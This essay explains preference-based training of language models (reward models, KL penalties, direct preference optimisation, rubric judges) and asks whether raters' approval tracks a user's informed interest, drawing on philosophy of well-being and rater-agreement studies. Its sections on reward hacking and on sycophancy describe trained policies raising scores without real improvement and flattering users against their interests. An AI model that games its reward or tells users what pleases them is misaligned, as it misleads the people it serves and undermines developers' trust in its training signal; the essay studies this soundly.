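# Rater approval and the user's informed interest in preference-based training

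## How do ratings become the goal a model is trained towards?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Companies that build chat assistants adopted it because helpfulness is hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise. Most people can compare two replies and pick the better one. RLHF comes late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from a vast number of web pages and books. Before the later stages, the model is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 before any such tuning. It completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The later stages, together called post-training, train the model to answer the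 question and stop.

The person whose judgment is used in training is usually not the person who asked. The requester writes the prompt and lives with the answer. The rater, who compares the answers, is classically a hired annotator but can also be a volunteer, the requester or another AI model. Training records the rater's approval, which is a favourable judgment based on what the rater knows when rating. The requester's informed interest is what would serve them, as they would judge it themselves if they knew the relevant facts and consequences. The method works in good part because approval and informed interest often coincide, but no step of the procedure measures informed interest.

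### From clicks to a score

In an invented example, a tenant types, "My landlord is keeping my deposit to repaint the flat. He can't do that, can he?" The model generates two answers, which differ because it draws each word partly at random. Answer A is a firm no, with a draft of a stern letter to the landlord. Answer B is longer and less pleasant, and advises the tenant to check local law, the lease and the state of the walls before writing to anyone, because the outcome depends on all three. A rater reads the prompt and both answers and clicks on A. That click, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is a preference label.

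*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

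Training runs through far more answers than anybody could read, so developers build a stand-in for the raters, the reward model. The InstructGPT team took the fine-tuned language model, removed its final layer, and had the network put out a single number r for any prompt and answer. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the clicks:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

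*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares reward scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If 73 raters out of 100 pick answer A over answer B, the matching gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1.0. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% of raters picking A, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

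Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predicted percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For each label, the loss, which training minimizes, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, as before, a reward model that scores the two answers equally has an average loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when A scores about 1.0 higher than B, because the predicted percentages then match the raters' split. With a gap of 2, it rises to 0.67, because the model gives B too low a probability and the loss is large for each of the 27 raters who chose B.

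That calculation uses only a prompt, two answers, and which of them won. It doesn't include whether the landlord may lawfully keep the deposit, what happened after the tenant sent the letter, or who the tenant was. The score can therefore only predict raters' choices. Truth affects it when raters notice and reward truth, which they often do. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), and a rater can catch that kind of error by reading. Raters' other habits affect the score in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. They suspect this is partly why InstructGPT, asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict it.

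The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, since adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer the answer to others, not that the answer is good. If both replies to the tenant misstate the law, the one raters prefer still gets the higher score.

### From a score to a goal

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. For each prompt, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is a prediction of raters' choices, so this process trains the model to maximise that prediction. In the InstructGPT set-up, each episode ended after one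 reply, so it could not include the tenant's next message or the landlord's.

Left to run freely, the process goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it was fitted on. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the model that training started from, and β sets the size of the penalty. (Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as before incurs a penalty of about 0.3, so the extra reward has to exceed that. In *Learning to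 summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty is meant to stop the policy from collapsing into one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to the reward model's training data.

The KL penalty does not steer the policy in any particular direction, as shown by a coding error at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The resulting model still wrote natural language, but it was optimised to produce text that raters would judge as bad as possible.

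Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while harming it. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the video game Pong. When they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys never ended. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the extreme case in language models is nonsensical text with a high score. To measure how reward hacking develops, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, until higher scores went with summaries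 that people liked less.

That failure lies between the reward model and the raters, and Stiennon and colleagues measured parts of it. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Developers can try to reduce this sort of error by gathering fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs, training a larger reward model, or raising β. The gap between the raters and the requester is a separate problem. A reward model that predicted every rater perfectly would not narrow that gap, and training would then push the policy towards the raters' own mistakes.

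Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known best solution to the KL-penalised objective, which is the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that optimisation can also enlarge a bias in the labels through this exponential weighting.) Solving for r gives the reward that any policy implies, which is β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss on the policy itself. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one. The KL penalty remains implicit in the reference to the starting model, as *A Survey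 of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. The method still learns from the same clicks, so it inherits whatever the raters missed.

### How the rater's task changed

The first raters in this line of work had an easier job. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Anyone could recognize a good backflip without a formula for one. The researchers gave the feedback for that demonstration themselves, so the people rating the backflips were also the people who wanted them.

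*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the idea to pretrained language models in 2019, and a year later Stiennon and colleagues made it work well on one task, summarising Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. The raters were now hired workers, but the researchers had defined quality for them as how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else, and they could check each summary against the post.

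InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and could be about anything. About 40 contractors labeled the data, with instructions to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues warn that labelers could misread what a user intended, and that they could not see the context in which a prompt or an answer would be used. The main result, that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, is real and was surprising at the time, but it measures approval. Labelers who had contributed nothing to the training data shared the preference, which rules out overfitting to one small team, but they too were judging prompts written by strangers.

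### What preference rewards do now

In 2022, the preference stage accounted for most of the difference between a chat assistant and a raw language model. The current version of Lambert's textbook, dated September 2026, describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training". It comes between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format by example, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematical problem or runs the code against tests. Lambert says the preference stage mainly shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify. Companies keep much of this work to themselves, so it is difficult to know how much each stage contributes to a given commercial assistant.

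Developers increasingly use rubrics for open-ended requests, where no program can check whether an answer is right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a written list of criteria, an LLM judge (a language model in the rater's place) that assesses the answer on each one, and a rule for adding up the results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no human preference labels. A version of GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for each prompt. A second model marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, and also grades the whole answer out of ten. Small programs check things like length limits and required words. The reward is a weighted average of all these scores. Four language models trained this way gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average over five benchmarks.

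This mainly changes who gives the approval. When a program checks the result, a wrong answer fails however well it reads, which avoids the problem, but only for tasks that have such a check. In Weng and colleagues' system, the programs check only surface features. The rest of the reward still comes from a judge that rates the finished answer and whose only information about the user is the prompt. An answer to the tenant's question would be judged this way.

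### Four ways to miss the requester's interest

Ratings can go wrong because the rater lacks context. The rater can't see where the tenant lives or what the lease says, and the better answer may depend on both. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, observe that raters have to infer the user's intent from the prompt, and report agreement between them as low as about 65% on such comparisons. A single missing fact can change which answer is better. For example, the best reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

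Sometimes a rater has all the available context and still cannot check the answer. For example, whether a landlord may charge for repainting is a point of law. A rater who doesn't know the law and has only a few minutes will be tempted to judge each reply by how assured and orderly it looks, which favors answer A because it looks very assured.

Raters may also like replies that side with the person asking. The tenant's question already leaned towards a no, and answer A said no. If raters prefer such replies, a policy trained on their choices will drift towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts or the users' own interests call for correction or doubt. Expertise alone may not prevent this, since a rater can know that the correction is right and still find the other reply nicer.

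Finally, the rater judges too early, before anyone can see how the advice turns out. Suppose the tenant sends the stern letter, and the landlord replies with photographs of crayon on every wall and a copy of the redecoration clause. The rater's choice of answer A is already in the training data by then, and the standard pipeline has no step for revising it.

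## What is a user's informed interest, and how could it be measured?

Claiming that a rating missed the requester's interest requires some idea of what that interest is. In another invented case, a woman has £20,000 in savings, and a friend wants her to put it into his bakery. She asks a chat assistant whether she should.

The user has asked for a recommendation on whether to put money into her friend's bakery, so a yes or no with some reasons would meet the request as worded. A yes would probably please her now, since she is fond of the friend and has already begun to picture the shop. But suppose the bakery is eight months behind on its rent. If she knew that, she might want to keep her money, or to lend him £2,000 that she could afford to lose. What is good for her may differ even from what she would want if she knew the facts. She might learn about the rent, put in everything anyway out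 of loyalty, and have nothing to live on when she loses her job. Some philosophers would say she got what was best for her by her own standards, and others that she knowingly harmed herself.

A rater can see the user's request and guess what would please her, but her informed interest depends on facts the rater may not know, such as her rent. Philosophers have long disputed whether a person's informed interest is the same as her good. The dispute matters for training because it shows which versions of "if she were informed" make sense.

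### Wanting with the facts in view

On the simplest desire-based theory of well-being, whatever a person wants is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the standard counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The obvious fix is to count only what she would want if informed. But a person can have the facts and fail to understand them, so the theory must add the capacity to understand. She may also need experience of the options, since reading about a life differs from living it, and she must reason competently from ends to means. Once Shemmer has added all these conditions, the person whose wishes count is very different from the actual person.

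The philosopher Richard Brandt had a fairly modest version. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) describes, in Brandt's words, as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Murphy (1999) points out that the facts need only be established ones. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy.

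Peter Railton, in "Facts and Values" (1986), required more information but also changed the question. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the procedure from a companion paper, also from 1986. It imagines a person, A, and a version of her, A+, who has full knowledge of herself and her circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The question is what A+ would want A to want if she were back in A's actual position. What A+ wants for herself doesn't count. In the bakery case, A+ might happily invest because she knows the trade perfectly and could turn the business round, but it doesn't follow that a woman who has never read a balance sheet should do the same.

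David Enoch (2005) asked why wishes that she doesn't have should carry any authority. People charge a watch's battery because there is a right time, whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the right time, charging the battery for the sake of accuracy would be pointless. Enoch argued that improving someone's desires likewise makes sense only if there is already a fact about her good for the improved desires to detect, in which case her desires aren't what makes it good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replied that there is a prior fact, but it concerns what the option would be like. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not for the thing on offer. The woman wants a share in the solvent bakery she imagines, which isn't what she is being offered.

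### How much information is enough?

Sobel (1994) had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, that the full-information account is unworkable. To compare lives properly, the informed self must know from the inside what each would be like, but some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has already kissed several people can no longer find out what the next kiss would have been like as a first kiss. The blogger gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes two solutions that Sobel considers. The informed self could sample the lives one after another, but then it would know too much to react as the person living each life would. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but then it may reach conflicting verdicts, with no agreed way to combine them.

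Rosati (1995), who calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor", added two objections, which Norlin (1995) restates plainly in a review. The first is that the advisor may care about things the actual person doesn't care about. If a woman hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to order chocolate pie gives her no reason to order it. The second is that Rosati doubts the idea of such an advisor is coherent. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer one of them.

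These objections seem right about *full* information, but most of the replies don't require it. Norlin notes that the objections don't apply to an account on which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing. gwern rejects the premise that the informed judge must never err, and cites Stephen Campbell's view that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati's objection that the account ties people to their current motives and leaves no room for asking what kind of person to become. He answers that a person's current motives already include her ideals. In 2009, Sobel himself still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

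*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) makes the distinction that matters most for training, between "ideal" and "informed" preferences. Ideal preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and Fumagalli abandons them as a standard for welfare. Informed preferences are those she can form from accurate information and considered judgment, and how much information that takes may vary with the person and the choice. The woman needs to know the rent arrears and the terms of the deal, and to consider honestly what she would live on if she lost the money, but she doesn't need to have lived as a baker. The objections still apply to choices that would change the chooser, such as whether to have a child, and in those cases there may be no definite answer about where her informed interest lies.

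Even a well-informed preference can look bad for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry retells John Rawls's case of a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some readers accept that this life is best for her, and others think the case refutes the informed-desire theory. A developer can leave that question open and still hold that an assistant shouldn't let someone invest without knowing the relevant facts.

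### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong starting point. On this view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, rather than consulting a finished ranking of outcomes, and the result shifts with context. A preference is therefore poor evidence of what someone values unless one also knows the reasons behind it.

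Part of their case concerns the mathematics of learning from choices. The usual model of a fallible chooser, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing option c proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. With two options, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference in utility in place of the difference in reward scores. The model treats mistakes as random deviations from the person's true utility, but real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and how a choice is framed affects what they pick.

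People's choices alone can't reveal both their preferences and their biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that the same choices fit a person who pursues her preferences imperfectly and one who works against her own preferences, and that favouring simpler explanations doesn't settle which is right. Inferring a user's informed interest from clicks, however many there are, therefore requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

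Their alternative is to train an assistant to meet the standards of its role as an assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A decent financial adviser, for example, asks what the savings are for and discloses the risks, whatever the client hopes to hear. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates a related point that annotators' comparisons in existing data are better understood as judgments of whether an answer meets certain criteria than as the end user's preferences. This description fits InstructGPT's contractors, who worked from instructions.

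This is a good account of what a preference label records, but we still need a notion of informed interest. Any plausible standard for a good assistant will include serving the person who asked, so someone has to check whether a given answer did. Written definitions for raters are one attempt to spell out what serving that person means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review and don't claim to offer a decisive argument for any one thesis.

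### Informing and overruling

The charge of paternalism is more serious for anyone who wants to build such a system. Nobody can observe the woman's informed preference, so in practice the company training the model would have to estimate it. Its estimate would shape the replies that many people receive, without their agreement or knowledge. The estimate also can't be purely factual, because it requires weighing a friendship against £20,000. Fumagalli quotes the economists Rizzo and Whitman, who hold that the right weighting of costs and benefits is "unavoidably subjective", and Sugden, who calls the hope of reconstructing people's informed preferences "a mirage". The company could easily end up estimating what the woman would want if she were as cautious as it is, rather than what she would want if she knew more. Worst of all, she has no way to object, because the company can attribute any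 disagreement to her being uninformed.

Having a theory of what is good for someone doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can combine a highly elitist view of well-being with a strict ban on paternalistic interference. Telling the woman about the rent leaves the decision with her. The philosopher Donald Hubin describes a similar case, in which a friend wants only to make as much money as possible and believes in a stock that Hubin knows will crash. It would be perverse of him to recommend the stock because she believes in it. She came for advice on achieving her ends, and her belief needs correcting.

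Shemmer proposes that advice becomes an imposition unless it can be justified, at least in principle, to the person receiving it or to somebody she has reason to trust. The economist Douglas Bernheim, whose work Fumagalli defends, sets a stricter test. He treats a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the available information, and if the person would choose differently without that error. If her choices merely vary with the setting, he leaves it undetermined which option is better for her. By this test, an assistant may correct a user's false belief that "the bakery is solvent", but not her reasoning that "he's my friend and I'd rather lose the money than let him down".

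I find this answer convincing for facts that plainly bear on the decision, but less so for the choice of which facts to include. A reply has to leave some out, and three paragraphs on how often bakeries fail could influence her as much as telling her what to do. If she had heard the risks and decided, an assistant that then refused to help with the letter to her friend would be overruling her, even if it had informed her well.

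### Four stand-ins

Since nobody can observe an informed interest directly, training or testing for it needs a substitute that somebody can collect.

One way to measure informed interest is to ask the woman to rate the advice after the outcome. By then she knows things no adviser could have told her, including how it feels to have her savings in a friend's shop. Researchers have begun to experiment with delayed ratings. But such ratings also depend on luck. Suppose the investment has a one in four chance of returning £60,000 and otherwise returns nothing. On average she gets back £15,000 for her £20,000, so on money alone it is a bad bet. Yet of every hundred people whom an assistant encouraged to take it, about twenty-five would triple their money and probably rate the advice highly. Only an average over many similar cases would show that the advice was bad. Most people also never see how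 the other choice would have gone, though she could at least see how the bakery did. And people adapt to what they have, so a contented rating years later may partly reflect lowered hopes.

An accountant with the bakery's books and the woman's bank statements could judge the advice on what was knowable at the time, which would remove much of the effect of luck. He would catch the arrears and any trap in the contract, but he can't determine how much weight she puts on the friendship. If he fills that gap with his own attitude to risk, his judgment is open to the paternalism objection. He also costs far more than a crowd worker with a prompt, and she has to let him see her finances.

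A measured outcome, such as a user's savings three years later, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a charming reply can't inflate it. But it covers only one part of the user's life, and whoever picks the measure decides which part matters. Luck affects it as much as it affects the user's own later rating. It also invites reward hacking, since a model trained to protect savings balances could score well by discouraging every investment, including good ones.

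That leaves the user's own judgment after reflection. Researchers could show her the accounts, give her a few days, and ask again which answer she would rather have had. This is close to Brandt's test and lets her weigh the money against the friendship herself. Bernheim suggests factual questions, which could check that she has understood the choice. She still can't take account of facts that nobody found, or be sure how the loss would feel. The method also assumes that a person has a reasonably steady view to report.

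There is a little evidence on that last point. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people, had participants compare pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The other 24 cases may not all be reversals, because participants could also choose "about the same".

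Suppose that each participant favoured one answer in every pair equally strongly, chose independently in each session, and never declared a tie. If p is the probability of choosing the favoured answer, the two sessions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. A single click would then go against the participant's usual preference one time in five, even though these participants knew exactly who was asking and why.

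The sample is very small, with 75 comparisons from only ten people. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed several. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could easily be chance. The study also didn't test reflection, since nobody gave the participants new facts or asked them to think harder in between. Some of the changes may not be noise. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that the same user may want different answers when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. The memory researchers dealt with the instability by testing their reward model only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out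 the close calls.

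## Who gives the ratings, and can they stand in for the person who asked?

A rater who isn't the requester has to imagine what the requester wanted. How much they have to imagine depends on how the developer collects the ratings, which varies a good deal across the main preference datasets.

### What each arrangement asks of the rater

InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had to guess the most about what the user wanted, because they judged answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. As a screening test, candidates flagged offensive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive requests. Ouyang and colleagues looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a survey, most were under 35, and 17 called their pay fair.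 The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

For borderline cases in the final evaluations, labelers had instructions to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. They therefore judged on the customer's behalf, but by their own tastes. Some customers were also building products for users of their own. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

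Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, had its raters write the requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset, now known as HH-RLHF. Workers asked a model for help with anything they liked, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and continued the conversation from there, producing about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and at one stage roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of it. The team chose whom to keep by spot-checking their writing rather than the quality of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well.

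By Bai and colleagues' account, these workers wrote the requests themselves, though *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) says they chose "as if they had written the requests". They simulated the need for an answer. A worker whose job is to write questions may ask about a rental deposit and know exactly what she asked, but she has no deposit at stake.

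Chatbot Arena is closer to ordinary use. Visitors to this public website type their own prompts, compare replies that usually come from two different models, and vote. Some of them presumably need the answer, but they still vote when they read it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a setting built for ranking models may lead people to pick whichever reply they personally like.

Other projects try to widen the range of people who rate. Community Alignment studies how values differ by having annotators in five countries choose among four replies. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, people across many countries rated replies in their own conversations. A wider range of raters matters if a company wants its model to suit more than one culture, but how the ratings are collected seems to matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable replies was much weaker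 in Community Alignment than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. Still, a broader panel doesn't bring any one rater closer to the tenant who asked.

Researchers can also describe the requester to the rater. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a short portrait of a user, then a coding prompt and two replies, and judged which reply served that person better. Their instructions were not to judge correctness. That makes sense for a study of how replies feel to use, but someone who wanted working code would care most about correctness.

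### What agreement between raters measures

Papers on preference data usually report how often raters agree. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so the baseline for these rates is 50%.

| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: labelers who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: labelers who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |
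| Stiennon and colleagues: labelers of summaries, with each other | 72–73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: the same labelers, with researchers | about 73% |
| Bai and colleagues: crowdworkers, with researchers | about 63% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because agreement depends on how close the two answers are. Bai and colleagues' figure comes from about 320 comparisons, and they suspect the sample was poor, since their reward model was also several points less accurate on it. Even so, they call 63% poor compared with the other two projects.

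None of these figures measures how often raters agree with the person who asked. Suppose 84 of 100 raters in the tenant's case prefer answer A, the firm no. Two raters drawn at random then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), which is about the InstructGPT rate. A majority vote over a large panel would almost always choose A, so nearly all the disagreement would disappear. The panel would still be wrong about the tenant if he would have wanted B after rereading his lease.

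Raters who disagree with each other can't all match the requester, so low agreement limits how often the average rater can match the requester's choices. If raters choose independently and agree 73% of the time, that limit is about 84%. At 63% agreement, it is about 75%. Higher agreement raises the limit, but the actual match rate can be anywhere below it.

Agreement can also rise because people settle on a common standard. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussions may well have made them better judges of summaries, but didn't include the people who had written the Reddit posts or anyone who needed a summary.

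A developer who discards comparisons that raters disagreed on, to raise the agreement rate, may get worse results. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a study of summarization, found that reward models gave better results downstream when their training data covered a range of agreement levels.

### Comparing the requester with an outsider

The obvious test is to have the requester and some outsiders judge the same conversation. Few published studies do this for chat assistants.

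The most direct study of whether outside raters can stand in for the user is *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025). Mechanical Turk workers held 314 conversations, each about 20 utterances long, with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In half of them, the worker described a personal emotional experience, and in the other half, the worker explored an assigned topic, such as the piano. Afterwards, the worker rated the conversation out of five. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same questions "as if they were the users". Both groups earned about $15 an hour.

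The outsiders' ratings matched the users' poorly. On a rank correlation, 1 would mean that both groups ranked the conversations in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.35 for the assigned topics and 0.14 for the emotional conversations, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the two groups' average ratings of the emotional conversations were almost identical, at 3.50 for outsiders and 3.47 for users, so someone who compared only the averages would have wrongly concluded that outsiders were excellent substitutes.

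One conversation suggests how a user and outside raters can come to score the same chat differently. The user began by writing rather formally about doing her taxes, and the system answered with "Ah" and "huh". Her writing became more casual as the chat went on. The outside raters, who read the whole transcript, scored the similarity between the two styles at 4.33 out of five, while she scored it 2. Numaya and colleagues think having to adjust may have put her off, while the outsiders noticed that the two sounded alike by the end.

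These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.14 correlation, based on 50 emotional conversations, runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.40. For the 0.35 correlation, based on 46 conversations on assigned topics, it runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.58. The outsiders also disagreed among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 on every question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if they were judging exactly the same thing as the user, the average of three raters that noisy could correlate with the user's rating at only about 0.7, so some of the gap between the outsiders' and users' ratings is noise. The conversations were also open-ended chats, and Numaya and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to conversations with a task.

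The original raters in HH-RLHF wrote the requests themselves, so their choices can also be compared with other people's. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 of the dataset's helpfulness comparisons again, with three people on each. Their choices appear to have matched the original labels 59% of the time, though the paper's wording is slightly unclear. Bai and colleagues had already dropped every comparison with the weakest stated preference, so the remaining ones weren't near-ties for the original raters.

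But the newcomers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the person who wrote the prompt. Their alpha with each other was 0.25, which for an evenly split two-way choice means that two of them agreed about 62% of the time. This favors hired raters, or at least counts against the idea that whoever writes a prompt always has special insight into the replies. It may also just reflect how little was at stake for people who were writing prompts for pay.

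*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers related evidence from outside chat assistants. It compared the emotions that writers reported in their own texts with the labels that readers gave. Readers often misidentified the emotion, though they did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. A rater has to make the same kind of guess before judging a reply to someone in distress. Even a rater who recognizes the emotion may not know which answer would help.

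Even a rating that perfectly matched the requester's would be limited, because the requester's rating also measures only approval. The tenant would quite possibly have picked answer A himself. When an outsider disagrees with him, the outsider's rating may be closer to his informed interest. Numaya and colleagues' study can't settle this, because it measured only what users liked, not what was good for them.

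### The case for hired raters

If the tenant would pick A, the best rater for him may be a stranger who knows tenancy law and has half an hour for the question. A company can hire and train that person, pay her to look things up, and dismiss her if her work is careless, but it can't do any of this with its users. The InstructGPT team onboarded its labelers, gave them detailed written instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked.

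People outside a small team can also share its preferences. The outside labelers who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team hadn't taken the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group. The small drop suggests that the labels weren't mostly personal whim. However, the outside labelers came from the same vendors, so the result shows only that hired raters resemble other hired raters. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need study.

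A reward model can also learn a good deal from noisy labels. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had prepared to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that another team had reported for people. Individual crowdworkers' lapses partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that most crowdworkers share don't.

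Raters often check less than this case assumes. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have discovered by clicking. de Langis and colleagues tracked what their raters read by blurring all the text except where the mouse pointed. The raters skipped more words towards the end of a reply, and more in the replies they rejected, so a caveat in the last paragraph could easily go unread. These raters earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which involved reading more than 3,000 words. A company that wants careful checking would have to pay for it, and these workers' habits are poor evidence of what well-paid specialists would do.

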